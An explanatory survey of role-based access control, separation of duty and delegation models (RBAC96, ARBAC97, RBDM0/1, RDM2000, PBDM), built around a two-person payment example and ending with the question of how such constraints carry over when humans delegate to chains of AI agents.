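# Role delegation and separation of duty, from human users to chains of AI agents

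## Roles, separation of duty and delegation

In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator of a computer system assigns permissions to roles, such as Treasurer or Clerk, and people get the permissions of the roles they hold. Separation of duty forbids any single party from carrying out all the conflicting steps of a sensitive task, such as both preparing and approving a payment. Delegation lets one party pass its authority to another, for example to a colleague who covers during an illness. Organisations often want all three in one system, but between 2001 and 2008 researchers showed that delegation can defeat separation of duty even when every individual check passes. The problem has returned with AI agents, which are programs that act for someone and may hand part of the work to other programs.

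### Users, roles and permissions

Roles appeared in multi-user computer systems in the 1970s, but by the mid-1990s vendors and researchers used the word to mean quite different things. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defined a family of models, usually known as RBAC96, whose definitions much of the later work builds on. The base model has sets of users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). A role is a job function or job title, with its authority and responsibility. A permission is an approval to use an object in a particular way, such as crediting an account. Permissions can only allow actions, so a designer who wants to forbid something writes a constraint.

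Two relations connect the sets:

- UA ⊆ U × R (user assignment) lists which users are members of which roles.
- PA ⊆ P × R (permission assignment) lists which permissions belong to which roles.

If UA contains the pair (Alice, Treasurer) and PA contains the pair (approve payment, Treasurer), then Alice may approve payments. A user can have many roles and a role can have many users, and the same is true of roles and permissions. Roles save work because people change jobs more often than the jobs change. When Alice leaves the finance department, an administrator deletes one pair from UA instead of finding and removing each of her permissions. Roles also make it easier to review who can do what. With Unix groups, by contrast, listing a group's members is quick, but finding out what the group may do generally means searching the whole file system.

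Users do not have to exercise all their roles at once. Alice opens a session, activates some of her roles in it, and has only the permissions of those roles until she activates others. Each session s belongs to a single user, written user(s), who stays the same for as long as the session lasts. The active roles must satisfy

roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}

and the permissions available in the session are all those that PA attaches to any of the active roles. This arrangement supports the principle of least privilege, according to which people should work with no more permissions than the task needs. Someone with a powerful role can leave it switched off most of the time.

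Many organisations also rank their roles. A role hierarchy is a partial order on R, written ≥, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. In a hospital, Physician is senior to Health-care Provider, so a physician can do everything a health-care provider can and usually more. Members of a senior role can activate any role below it, even if UA does not assign them to that role.

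RBAC96 adds constraints, conditions that the relations and sessions must meet. The most common one declares two roles mutually exclusive, so that one user may not hold both, or may not use both at the same time. Purchasing manager and accounts payable manager are a typical pair, since a person with both roles could order goods from a fictitious supplier and pay the bill. An organisation can constrain PA in the same way so that, for example, only one of the two roles can have the permission to issue checks. Hierarchies make these constraints harder to apply. If Programmer and Test Engineer are mutually exclusive and a Project Supervisor inherits from both, every supervisor breaks the rule. Sandhu and colleagues thought this was acceptable in some organisations but not in others, and left the choice open.

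They also expected constraints to make decentralisation safe. They argued that once an organisation has declared which roles exclude each other, it can let other people assign users to roles without putting its overall policy at risk. This is reasonable if the constraints capture everything the policy is meant to prevent, and much of the later research tests whether they do.

### What the separation is for

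*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) uses purchase orders to explain the purpose of separation of duty. A person who both creates and approves orders can invent one and pocket the money. If different people must create and approve orders, fraud is still possible, but at least two people have to conspire, and they are much more likely to be discovered.

Separation of duty also means that a second person can catch errors. David Clark and David Wilson, whose integrity policy for commercial systems Simon and Zurko summarise, counted it as one of the two main mechanisms against both fraud and error. In 1973 Roger Needham compared the arrangement to a lock with two keys, which no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open. Protection against fraud and error depends on the two people being independent of each other, and Clark and Wilson suggested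 choosing staff for a task at random so that people planning fraud together could not count on being assigned to the same task.

Simon and Zurko found no single accepted meaning of the term, and they collected the versions then in use. Four of them matter here, each stated for a pair of conflicting roles:

- Static: no user may be a member of both roles.
- Simple dynamic: a user may be a member of both roles but may not activate them at the same time.
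- Object-based: a user may activate both roles but may not act on an object that he or she has already acted on.
- Operational: a user may be a member of both roles only if their combined permissions do not cover every step of a business task.

Static separation is the easiest to enforce, because the system only has to check UA when someone changes it. Simon and Zurko considered it too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. Simple dynamic separation is more flexible but rather weak on its own, because an employee could create an order, switch roles, and then approve the same order. Object-based separation prevents this, but it requires a record of who has acted on what.

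Object-based and operational separation of duty can both be stricter than a business needs. Under object-based separation, a user cannot act on the same order twice, even when the second action is harmless. Under operational separation, a user cannot have the permissions for a whole task, even if they never use them all on one order. Simon and Zurko therefore proposed combining the two in history-based separation of duty, which lets a user hold the permissions for every step but not perform all the steps on the same object.

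### A payment with two steps

In this example, a company requires two different members of the Treasurer role to handle each payment, one to prepare it and the other to approve it. Alice and Carol are Treasurers. Bob is a Clerk who may receive the Treasurer role when a Treasurer is absent. The example is adapted from *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2008), where the task is issuing checks and Carol does not appear.

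Wang and colleagues describe such a task as a workflow ⟨S, ≺, C⟩, where S is the set of steps, ≺ is their order and C is the set of constraints. For the payment:

- S = {prepare, approve}
- prepare ≺ approve
- C = {ct⟨prepare, approve, ≠⟩}

The constraint holds if different users perform the two steps. The system checks this at the later step. For example, when somebody asks to approve a payment, the system looks up who prepared it and refuses if it was the same person.

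Mutually exclusive roles would not help here, because both permissions belong to Treasurer. Alice may prepare payments and approve them, but she may not do both for the same payment. This rule is closest to the object-based form, and it depends on the history of each payment. Sandhu and colleagues had placed control over sequences of operations outside RBAC, where designers could build it on top. So before Alice can approve a payment, RBAC checks that she is a Treasurer, and the workflow system checks that someone else prepared the payment.

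### Assigning a role and delegating it

Suppose Carol falls ill. Alice cannot complete a payment alone, so someone has to give Bob the Treasurer role. Under RBAC96, an administrator adds the pair (Bob, Treasurer) to UA and removes it when Carol returns. Schaad's *Detecting Conflicts in a Role-based Delegation Model* (2001) uses the same example of a sick employee to argue that a formal request to an administrator is often too slow, and that colleagues should be able to pass authority among themselves.

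Delegation lets Carol, the delegator, give her role to Bob, the delegatee. The delegation models that researchers built from 2000 onwards differ in many details, but they all differ from administration in the same basic way. *Delegation in Role-Based Access Control* (Crampton and Khambhammettu, 2006) points out that a delegator must hold the permission he or she passes on, whereas an administrator need not. For example, a system administrator can make Bob a Treasurer without being able to approve payments. Administration is also usually centralized among a few people whose job it is, while delegation is spread among everyone who has something to delegate.

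For this reason, organisations normally restrict delegation. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the company writes one rule for who may transfer a role and another for who may receive it. For the payment, these rules would let any Treasurer transfer the role to any Clerk. The company intends this for illness or absence, but neither rule mentions them, so the system would accept the same delegation on a day when Carol is at work.

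A delegation can be a grant, in which the delegator keeps the role, or a transfer, in which the delegator loses it until the delegation is revoked. If Carol grants the Treasurer role to Bob, Alice, Carol and Bob can all act as Treasurer. If she transfers it, only Alice and Bob can. Barka and Sandhu made the same distinction in 2000 in *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, calling the two forms monotonic and non-monotonic delegation.

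Transfer seems the more cautious choice for a sensitive role because it does not increase the number of people who can use it. But it is harder to implement in a hierarchy. If Carol is also Finance Director, and that role inherits from Treasurer, she could still approve payments after transferring the Treasurer role. Crampton and Khambhammettu therefore define several versions of transfer. In the strictest, Carol loses the Treasurer role and everything below it, regardless of her other roles. In a looser version, she keeps whatever she inherits through another role assigned to her.

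In a revocation, a delegator takes back a delegated role. The delegatee loses the role and, if it was transferred, the delegator regains it.

### Who counts as a user

All the rules above compare users, so it matters what a user is. Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being. They wrote that the concept could be extended to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots", immobile computers or even networks of computers, but kept to humans for simplicity. *Rationale for the RBAC96 Family of Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1996), published the same year, defines a user more broadly, as a human being or an autonomous agent.

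The same uncertainty appears in the papers on delegation. Barka and Sandhu repeated the wider definition. They listed delegation from human to machine, from machine to machine and "perhaps even" from machine to human, and observed that most of the existing literature dealt with machines as delegatees. But they studied only delegation between humans, which had received less attention. In their "agent-acted" delegation, the agent is a third party, such as another professor, who carries out the delegation on the delegator's behalf. Zhang, Ahn and Chu presented the RDM2000 model in *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (2003). They noted that the concept of a user could include "intelligent autonomous agents", machines and even networks, but limited it to human beings, again for simplicity.

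The simplification was sensible at the time, but separation of duty depends heavily on it. A computer compares user identifiers, which only stand in for people. Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation fails if one person has two identifiers, because that person could then prepare a payment under one and approve it under the other. Simon and Zurko likewise wanted duties divided between different people, regardless of how many identities each person logs in with.

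A program that works for Alice is hard to represent in this scheme. If it runs inside her session, the system attributes everything it does to her, since a session has only one user. If the company registers the program as a separate user, as the wider definition permits, a check that requires two different users will accept Alice and her program. Sandhu saw a related difficulty in activating roles. He wanted a trusted path for this, a channel that guarantees that the request comes from the user and not from a program acting on the user's behalf.

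An agent is a program that is driven by a language model and acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose work it does. A sub-agent is another agent to which the first agent hands part of that work. A delegation chain is the ordered list of parties through which authority passed, from the first holder to the one who acts. If Carol passes authority to her agent and the agent passes some of it to a sub-agent, the chain consists of Carol, the agent and the sub-agent, in that order.

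The performer of a step in a task is the party that carries it out, and the source is the party whose own role membership supplies the authority for it. Wang and colleagues drew this distinction for human users. With agents it helps to add the instructor, the party whose request caused the step, whether or not it supplied the authority. Suppose Carol is ill and has transferred her role to Bob. Alice prepares a payment and asks Bob to approve it. For the approval, Bob is the performer, Carol is the source and Alice is the instructor. This is acceptable as long as Bob reads the payment before he approves it.

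Which constraints still apply when a person delegates authority to an agent, which then delegates it to a sub-agent? Which of them did the system check only for the person?

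## Role assignment by administrators, from 1997

One security officer can manage the whole of UA, the list of who holds which role, in a small company, but this is not practical in a large one. Li and Tripunitara's *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* cites a case study of Dresdner Bank, whose system had around 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. An organisation of that size has to let many administrators assign people to roles, and it needs rules about which administrator may assign which people to which roles.

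ARBAC97 (administrative RBAC '97) was an early and influential set of such rules. Sandhu, Bhamidipati and colleagues (1997) gave a preliminary description in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, and Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999) published the complete model under the same title. ARBAC97 uses roles to manage roles. In addition to ordinary roles, it has administrative roles, whose members may change the RBAC relations. A chief security officer decides who holds the administrative roles.

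Sandhu and colleagues pointed out that a constraint such as mutual exclusion is necessary when many administrators assign roles, but only a convenience when a single officer makes every assignment, because a careful officer could get much the same result without it.

### Three parts

ARBAC97 has a separate part for each relation that administrators may change:

- URA97 governs user-role assignment, and so changes to UA.
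- PRA97 governs permission-role assignment, and so changes to PA.
- RRA97 governs the role hierarchy, including the creation and deletion of roles.

The division reflects who usually does the work. In a bank, the people who run an application know that a teller needs to credit and debit accounts, while the personnel department decides who becomes a teller.

URA97 matters most here. Its main relation is

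can_assign ⊆ AR × CR × 2^R

where AR is the set of administrative roles, CR is the set of conditions that one can write using ordinary roles, and 2^R is the set of all subsets of R. If can_assign contains (x, y, Z), then a member of the administrative role x may assign a user to any role in Z, provided that the user satisfies the condition y. Members of administrative roles senior to x may do so too.

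The condition y, called a prerequisite condition, combines role names with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). A role name is true for a user who belongs to that role, directly or through a more senior role, and its negation is true for everyone else.

Administrators usually write Z as a range in the hierarchy. Sandhu and colleagues use an engineering department as an example. All its employees belong to the role ED. Its first project has a basic engineer role E1, a production engineer role PE1 and a quality engineer role QE1 above that, and a project lead role PL1 at the top. The rule

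can_assign(PSO1, ED, [E1, PL1))

lets the project's security officer, PSO1, assign any member of ED to E1, PE1 or QE1. The square bracket includes E1 and the round bracket excludes PL1, so PSO1 cannot appoint a project lead.

Ranges save work when the organisation changes. If the department starts a third project, a rule that covers everything between ED and the director's role will also cover the new roles. But a rule can also end up covering roles that its writer did not foresee, and Sandhu and colleagues warned that changes to the hierarchy could drastically alter what a range means.

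### Separation of duty as a condition

A negated condition can keep two roles apart. Sandhu and colleagues give PSO1 these two rules:

- can_assign(PSO1, ED ∧ ¬QE1, [PE1, PE1])
- can_assign(PSO1, ED ∧ ¬PE1, [QE1, QE1])

PSO1 can therefore make a member of the department either a production engineer or a quality engineer, but not both. This exclusion applies only to PSO1. The department's security officer, DSO, can put the same person in both roles, because DSO's rule requires only membership of ED. Another rule in the example lets PSO1 promote to project lead anyone who already holds both roles, a combination that only a more powerful administrator could have given them.

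The system also checks the condition only when an administrator assigns the role. Suppose PSO1 makes Bob a production engineer, and DSO later makes him a quality engineer. Bob keeps both roles, even though PSO1 could not have assigned him the first if he had already held the second. Sandhu and colleagues considered this correct, and described prerequisite conditions as enabling conditions rather than invariants. An organisation that wants a lasting exclusion can declare the two roles mutually exclusive in a separate constraint. An assignment then succeeds only if a can_assign rule authorises it and it satisfies every constraint.

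The other two parts of ARBAC97 also affect separation of duty. PRA97 uses the same kind of condition for permissions, so PSO1 can pass a project lead's permission down to production engineers or to quality engineers, but not to both. RRA97 can let an administrator bypass the exclusion between the two engineering roles. If PSO1 may edit the hierarchy between E1 and PL1, PSO1 can make PE1 junior to QE1, which gives every quality engineer the permissions of a production engineer without anyone using a can_assign rule. RRA97 restricts edits to the hierarchy, but mainly to prevent side effects on roles outside the administrator's range. A separate mutual-exclusion constraint would help here too, as long as the system checks it when someone edits the hierarchy.

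### Two rules for the payment

The payment example shows how easily a set of rules can go wrong. So far, the Treasurer role has carried both permissions. Suppose the company replaces it with two roles, Preparer and Approver, and lets its personnel officers assign clerks to them under these rules:

- can_assign(Personnel Officer, Clerk ∧ ¬Approver, {Preparer})
- can_assign(Personnel Officer, Clerk, {Approver})

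The company wants no one to hold both roles. The Preparer rule refuses anyone who is already an Approver, but the Approver rule has no matching condition. What happens to Bob, who is a Clerk, depends on the order of the assignments:

| Order of assignments | Check at the first | Check at the second | Bob's new roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver, then Preparer | Bob is a Clerk: passes | Bob is already an Approver: fails | Approver |
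| Preparer, then Approver | Bob is a Clerk and not an Approver: passes | Bob is a Clerk: passes | Preparer and Approver |

In the second case, both assignments follow the rules. Two officers could make them several months apart, and neither would see anything irregular. Bob could then prepare a payment and approve it himself, unless the workflow system also checks who prepared it.

To repair the rules, the company adds the missing condition:

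can_assign(Personnel Officer, Clerk ∧ ¬Preparer, {Approver})

If nobody holds both roles at the start, nobody can now obtain both under these two rules. Each rule requires that the user does not already hold the other role, and removing a role cannot give anyone both. This assumes that no other rule leads to either role and that the hierarchy stays the same. If another rule let an officer appoint a Finance Director, whose role inherits from both Preparer and Approver, that person would obtain both. The repair also doesn't affect people who already hold both roles, because the rules apply only to new assignments.

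Even the repaired rules do not account for what Bob has already done. An officer may remove him from Preparer on Tuesday and make him an Approver on Wednesday, and he could then approve a payment he prepared on Monday. The company still needs the workflow check to prevent this.

### What a sequence of assignments can reach

A careful reader can find the mistake when there are only two rules, but a real policy may have hundreds of rules and many administrators. Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues (2011) observed in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* that changes by one administrator may interact with changes by another in unintended ways. The system checks each assignment alone, but a series of permitted assignments can still lead to an unsafe state. Showing that a policy is safe therefore requires considering every state that administrators could reach by making permitted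 changes in any order.

Li and Tripunitara turned this into a precise question. They treat the access control system as a set of states, each consisting of UA, PA and the role hierarchy, together with rules that determine how one state may change into another. A property is possible if it holds in at least one reachable state, and necessary if it holds in all of them. For the payment, the company wants the following to be necessary:

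users(Preparer) ∩ users(Approver) = ∅

In other words, no reachable state may contain a user who is in both roles.

Their analysis can also identify the people the organisation depends on. In one of their examples, a project lead must be a full-time employee, and only one person, in human resources, can make anyone full-time. A part-time engineer therefore cannot become a project lead unless that person acts. If the organisation trusts that person, it can rule out the promotion. Li and Tripunitara suggested that a security officer run such an analysis before giving anyone new administrative powers, and go ahead only if the result is acceptable.

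However, they did not cover mutual-exclusion constraints or negated conditions, which the payment rules rely on. Jha, Li and colleagues (2008) included both in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*. They showed that one can reproduce a constraint that excludes two roles by adding a negated condition to every rule that assigns either of them. The company repaired its payment rules this way. Their analysis checks whether a particular user can obtain a particular role. To find out whether Bob can hold both Preparer and Approver, one adds an artificial role that requires both and checks whether Bob can obtain it.

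Jha and colleagues also describe a bank where no one may be a loan officer and a cashier at the same time. Employees may move from one job to the other, but the bank also separates duties among its administrators, and wants at least two of them to take part in each move. One administrator manages each of the two roles, and another manages the basic Employee role. A cashier who wants to become a loan officer may need all three. The cashier administrator removes the old role. If the person was an employee only through the cashier role, the employee administrator then has to restore the basic role before the loan administrator can assign the new one.

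How hard it is to answer such questions depends on what the rules contain. Li and Tripunitara showed that, without negated conditions or exclusion constraints, a computer can check mutual exclusion in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the policy. Checking whether one role's members will always be a subset of another's is coNP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Jha and colleagues found that, with negated conditions or exclusion constraints and with administrators who can also remove roles, even deciding whether one user can obtain one role is PSPACE-complete, which is generally believed to be harder still. Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues (2006) had proved the same for ARBAC policies in an earlier version of their paper, partly by relating the question to planning problems in artificial intelligence. If administrators can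 never remove roles, the problem becomes NP-complete, because a user can gain each role only once and every sequence is short, although there may be very many sequences to try. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the rules have only positive conditions and there are no exclusion constraints, or if the rules have no conditions at all, as in Oracle's database. Stoller, Yang and colleagues (2007), in *Efficient Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, found methods that take polynomial time when a certain measure of difficulty, often small in practice, is fixed. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) showed that a similar question for next-generation access control, a newer model that uses attributes, is coNP-complete under mild assumptions, and that realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes come close to the worst case for their algorithm.

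These results describe the hardest cases, and many policies are easier to analyse. Jha and colleagues tested two existing tools, a model checker and a logic programming system, after first discarding the rules that could not affect the answer. In one randomly generated policy with 100 roles and 250 rules, only 20 rules remained, and both tools finished in under a second. Without this step, the model checker did not finish within 30 minutes. In a smaller policy with 25 roles and 79 rules, 57 rules remained. The model checker took 73 seconds, and the logic programming system ran out of memory. The researchers expected that only a small proportion of a large organisation's roles would matter for any one question. However, they tested policies that they had written by hand or generated at random, all far smaller than Dresdner Bank's.

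ARBAC97 also makes analysis easier by assuming that administrative roles are separate from ordinary ones, so the rules that assign people to ordinary roles cannot create new administrators. To find out what Bob can obtain, an analyst only has to follow Bob's own roles. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, sought a better way to analyze policies without this separation, because the only known method tracked every user at once and produced too many states for a practical tool. Yang, Gofman and colleagues worked on the same problem in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration*. The problem is relevant to delegation between colleagues, where anyone who receives a role may also become able to pass it on.

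### Roles that come from a colleague

Even correct can_assign rules restrict only administrators. Suppose Bob is an Approver and Carol is a Preparer. If Carol falls ill, a personnel officer cannot make Bob a Preparer, because the rule for that role excludes Approvers. But if the company also allows delegation, Carol may be able to give him her role. In Barka's doctoral dissertation (2002), a separate relation, can-delegate, controls such delegation, so the system need not consult can_assign. With Carol's role, Bob can both prepare and approve payments, unless the company repeats the exclusion in its delegation rules or has a mutual-exclusion constraint that also counts delegated roles.

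Wang and Osborn (2006), in *Delegation in the Role Graph Model*, noted that users can delegate while the system is running without an administrator taking part. An administrator may therefore not know about a delegation. They also criticised an earlier delegation model in which a few users could collect permissions through several delegations. The analyses of administrative rules would not reveal this, because they consider only the changes that administrators can make.

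## Role delegation by users, 2000 to 2008

Suppose Alice, a Treasurer, falls ill on a Friday evening and a payment is due the next morning. No administrator is at work to add Bob to UA. If the system doesn't let Alice delegate her role, she may tell Bob her password, and the system will then record Bob's approval of the payment as hers. Zhang and colleagues warned that without delegation, users may see security as a hindrance and bypass it.

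Between 2000 and 2008, researchers published several models that let users delegate their roles under rules that the system can enforce. To compare them, assume that the company has a single Treasurer role with both payment permissions. Alice and Carol are Treasurers, Bob and Dan are Clerks, and the Finance Director role inherits from Treasurer. The company has also declared Treasurer and Auditor mutually exclusive, because auditors should not review their own payments. Alice wants to delegate her role to Bob. The models differ in what Bob receives, whether he can pass it on to Dan, and what the system checks before allowing the delegation.

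### Nine ways in which delegations differ

Barka and Sandhu began by listing the characteristics that a delegation between people can have. They found nine, each with two options:

| Characteristic | Options |
|---|---|
| Permanence | The delegation ends after a time, or the delegatee replaces the delegator for good |
| Monotonicity | The delegator keeps the role (a grant) or loses it (a transfer) |
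| Totality | The delegatee receives the whole role or part of it |
| Administration | The delegator carries out the delegation, or a third party does so on the delegator's behalf |
| Levels | The delegatee may pass the role on, or may not |
| Multiple delegation | The delegator may delegate to several people at once, or to only one |
| Agreement | The delegatee has to accept the role first, or has no choice |
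| Cascading revocation | Ending one membership also ends those that depend on it, or does not |
| Grant dependency | Only the delegator may revoke the delegation, or any original member of the role may |

Some of these affect security in ways that are easy to miss. For example, if the delegatee cannot refuse a delegation, a malicious user could create many files and delegate them to a colleague, who would then exceed their storage quota and be unable to work.

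Nine characteristics with two options each allow 512 combinations, and Barka and Sandhu looked for the few useful in business. For permanent delegation, they kept only one combination, in which the delegator personally transfers the whole role. If Alice leaves the treasury for good, she has no reason to keep the role, and if she passed on only half of it, neither she nor Bob could do the job properly.

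Temporary delegation left more options. Barka and Sandhu preferred grants here, in which Alice keeps the role, because she is still responsible for it while she is away. She can then correct Bob's mistakes, or take over if he suddenly loses his membership. They considered both whole and partial delegation useful, but excluded delegation in several steps because earlier research suggested it was very complicated. They based these choices on examples and their own view of what businesses need, and later researchers brought back several of the options they had excluded.

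### RBDM0: the whole role, in one step

The first model to come out of this work was RBDM0 (role-based delegation model zero), which Barka and Sandhu, in *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions* (2000), built on the simplest form of RBAC96, without a role hierarchy. RBDM0 divides the members of each role into two groups. Original members got the role from an administrator, and delegated members got it from an original member. The model therefore splits user assignment into two relations:

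- UAO ⊆ U × R lists the original memberships.
- UAD ⊆ U × R lists the delegated memberships.
- UA = UAO ∪ UAD, and UAO ∩ UAD = ∅.

The last condition means that nobody can be both an original and a delegated member of the same role. Both kinds of member have all the role's permissions. The delegator chooses a duration for each membership in UAD, and the membership ends automatically when the time is up.

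A further relation controls who may delegate to whom:

can-delegate ⊆ R × R

If can-delegate contains the pair (a, b), any original member of role a may delegate a to any original member of role b. For instance, a university might let professors delegate their role to secretaries and teaching assistants, but not to students. A role cannot be paired with itself, since its members already hold it.

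The company adds (Treasurer, Clerk) to can-delegate. On Friday evening Alice delegates her role to Bob for three days, and the system adds (Bob, Treasurer) to UAD. Bob can now prepare and approve payments, just as Alice can. He cannot pass the role on to Dan, because only original members can delegate. His membership ends on Monday evening, unless a Treasurer ends it sooner.

The Treasurer who removes Bob need not be Alice, because RBDM0 lets any original member of a role remove any delegated member. This keeps the records simple, since they do not have to include who delegated the role. UAD contains Bob's membership and its duration, but no link to Alice. In the payment example, the records show that Bob is the performer of a step, but not whether Alice or Carol was the source of his membership.

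RBDM0 also has no separation-of-duty constraint. Even if the company leaves the pair (Treasurer, Auditor) out of can-delegate, Bob can receive the Treasurer role while he is an Auditor if he is also a Clerk, because the pair (Treasurer, Clerk) allows it. Can-delegate can only require membership of one role, whereas an ARBAC97 rule could require that a user be a Clerk and not an Auditor. The model also omits sessions, so it cannot express a dynamic rule about which roles a user may activate together.

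### Partial and two-step delegation

One of the extensions Barka and Sandhu sketched in the same paper was partial delegation, which divides each role's permissions into delegable and non-delegable ones. Original members have all the permissions, while delegated members have only the delegable ones. The company could make "prepare payment" delegable and "approve payment" non-delegable. Bob could then prepare Saturday's payment, but a Treasurer would have to approve it. An administrator makes this division in advance for everyone who has the role, so Alice cannot delegate different permissions to Bob than to Dan.

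For two-step delegation, they added a third relation, UADD, for people who receive a role from a delegated member:

UA = UAO ∪ UAD ∪ UADD

If Bob passes the Treasurer role to Dan, the system adds (Dan, Treasurer) to UADD. This entry shows that Dan is two steps away from an original member, but not that he got the role from Bob or that Bob got it from Alice.

### RBDM1 and role hierarchies

Delegation becomes harder to define when roles inherit from each other. In *Role-Based Delegation Model/ Hierarchical Roles (RBDM1)* (2004), Barka and Sandhu distinguished explicit members, who belong to a role directly, from implicit members, who belong to it through a more senior role. The Finance Director, for example, is an implicit member of Treasurer. Members of more senior roles already have the role's permissions, so RBDM1 allows delegation only downwards, to members of junior roles, or across,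 to members of roles that are neither senior nor junior.

In Barka and Sandhu's example of delegation across the hierarchy, a sales manager delegates his role to an auditor so that the auditor can examine the sales department. If the manager delegates the whole role, the auditor can also do the work being audited.

The main question in RBDM1 is which members a pair in can-delegate covers. Barka and Sandhu tested the possible answers on an engineering project like the one in ARBAC97. Suppose can-delegate lets project leads delegate to basic engineers. If the rule covers only explicit members, a project lead can delegate to a basic engineer but not to a production engineer, who is more senior and presumably better qualified. If it covers only implicit members, the project lead cannot delegate at all, although the director above the lead can. Barka and Sandhu found both results unreasonable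 and chose the most liberal interpretation, which covers explicit and implicit members on both sides.

This solves the seniority problem, but it also lets the project lead delegate the quality engineer role to a production engineer. RBDM1 lacks the negated conditions that prevented one user from holding both roles in ARBAC97, and it has no constraint to replace them.

Under RBDM1, Bob gets the company's Treasurer role and implicit membership of any roles below it, again for a limited time and without the right to pass it on. If Alice is too ill to use a computer, the Finance Director can delegate the role to Bob instead.

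### RDM2000: recording who delegated to whom

Zhang, Ahn and Chu, in *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation* (2001), presented RDM2000, which allows delegation in several steps through a role hierarchy. They developed it further in their paper of 2003. In their view, RBDM0 lacked a formal connection between original and delegated memberships, and they supplied one with the delegation relation:

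DLGT ⊆ UA × UA

Each element of DLGT has the form ((u, r), (u′, r′)), which means user u, acting in role r, delegated role r′ to user u′. The two roles may be the same, or r′ may be junior to r. When Alice delegates to Bob, the system records ((Alice, Treasurer), (Bob, Treasurer)). If Bob then delegates to Dan, it adds ((Bob, Treasurer), (Dan, Treasurer)).

A series of such records forms a delegation path, and all the paths that start from the same original membership form a delegation tree. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with a police department. John, a director, needs officers from two projects to work together. He makes Cathy a lead officer on Project 1, and she brings in Mark and Lewis as collaborators. John also makes David a collaborator on Project 2. The tree looks like this:

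- (John, Director)
  - (Cathy, Lead Officer 1)
    - (Mark, Collaborator 1)
    - (Lewis, Collaborator 1)
  - (David, Collaborator 2)

The path from John through Cathy to Mark is a delegation chain. John's original membership has depth 0, Cathy's delegated membership has depth 1, and Mark's has depth 2. Roles can become weaker further down the tree, because each person can delegate a role junior to their own. RDM2000 prevents loops by not letting anyone receive a role they already have, whether directly or by inheritance.

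The rules about who may delegate have three parts:

can_delegate ⊆ R × CR × N

R is the set of roles, CR is the set of prerequisite conditions, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from ARBAC97, and N is the set of natural numbers. The number limits the depth of delegation. For example, the company could write

can_delegate(Treasurer, Clerk ∧ ¬Auditor, 2)

When Alice asks to delegate her role to Bob, the system checks that:

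- Alice has activated Treasurer, or a role senior to it, in her current session.
- She has the right to delegate that role. An original member always does. A delegated member does only if the previous delegator allowed it.
- The delegated role is Treasurer or a role junior to it.
- Bob satisfies the condition, so he is a Clerk and not an Auditor.
- The depth of Alice's membership is less than 2.

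Alice's depth is 0, so her request passes. If she allows Bob to delegate further, the system makes the same checks when he delegates to Dan. Bob's depth is 1, which is below the limit, and the condition now applies to Dan. Dan's depth would be 2, so he could not pass the role on to anyone.

Zhang and colleagues combined the depth limit with the delegator's permission so that the organisation decides how long a chain may be and each delegator decides who may extend it. The limit alone would stop the chain after two steps, but Alice could still delegate to any number of users, who could all delegate in turn. If the delegator's permission were the only control, the length of the chain would be entirely up to the users.

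A prerequisite condition protects the company only if every rule for the role includes it, because the system allows a delegation if any one can_delegate rule permits it. Suppose the company adds a second rule, can_delegate(Treasurer, Clerk, 1), for short absences and forgets to exclude auditors. Alice can then delegate to Bob even if he is an Auditor, unless a separate constraint prevents it. The payment rules for administrators had a similar flaw when one of them lacked a negated condition.

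RDM2000 records the whole delegation chain but does not use it to decide whether Bob may approve a particular payment. Its access rule permits an action if the user has activated a role with the necessary permission, whether an administrator assigned the role or another user delegated it. The system uses the chain to authorise or revoke delegations, and keeps it for later investigations.

Zhang and colleagues built a web-based prototype for the police. A central service received each delegation request, converted the relevant rules and memberships into a logic program, and looked for a proof that the policy allowed it. In one logged request from December 2001, a lead officer delegated the role of participant officer to a reserve officer for 30 days, and the service approved it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that users would delegate responsibly, but in case they did not, the prototype logged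 every delegation and revocation so that security officers could review them periodically.

### PBDM: one permission at a time

If the payment on Saturday only needs approval, Bob does not need to be able to prepare payments as well. But in the models so far, Alice cannot freely choose a single permission to give him. RBDM0's extension lets administrators withhold some permissions from all delegatees. RDM2000 lets Alice delegate a junior role, but this helps only if a junior role contains the right permissions.

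Zhang, Oh and Sandhu (2003), in *PBDM*, made the permission the unit of delegation. The first version of their permission-based delegation model, PBDM0, works in three steps:

1. Alice creates a temporary role, D1.
2. She assigns the permission "approve payment" to D1.
3. She assigns Bob to D1.

Bob can now approve payments but cannot prepare them, unless he gets that permission elsewhere. Alice can put several permissions or whole roles in D1, and she can later remove one permission without ending the delegation. If the rules allow further delegation, Bob can create his own temporary role, D2, and put some or all of D1's permissions in it for Dan.

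RBAC attaches permissions only to roles, so Alice needs a temporary role. In 2010, *Managing Delegation in Access Control Models* still found no model that covered every requirement for delegation in RBAC.

A temporary role must not have an ordinary role above it in the hierarchy. If Alice could place D1 below Clerk, every Clerk would inherit the right to approve payments. PBDM0 also has a can_delegate rule with a prerequisite condition, a set of permissions and a maximum depth. The rule

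can_delegate(Treasurer, Clerk, {approve payment}, 1)

would let Alice delegate the approval permission to any Clerk, who could not pass it on.

Zhang, Oh and Sandhu nevertheless considered PBDM0 risky, because administrators do not manage or monitor the temporary roles. A malicious user could give powerful permissions to a junior colleague without the administrators noticing. PBDM1 therefore divides each ordinary role into a regular part and a delegatable part, and an administrator decides which permissions go into each. Alice has both parts, but she can choose permissions for her temporary roles only from the delegatable one.

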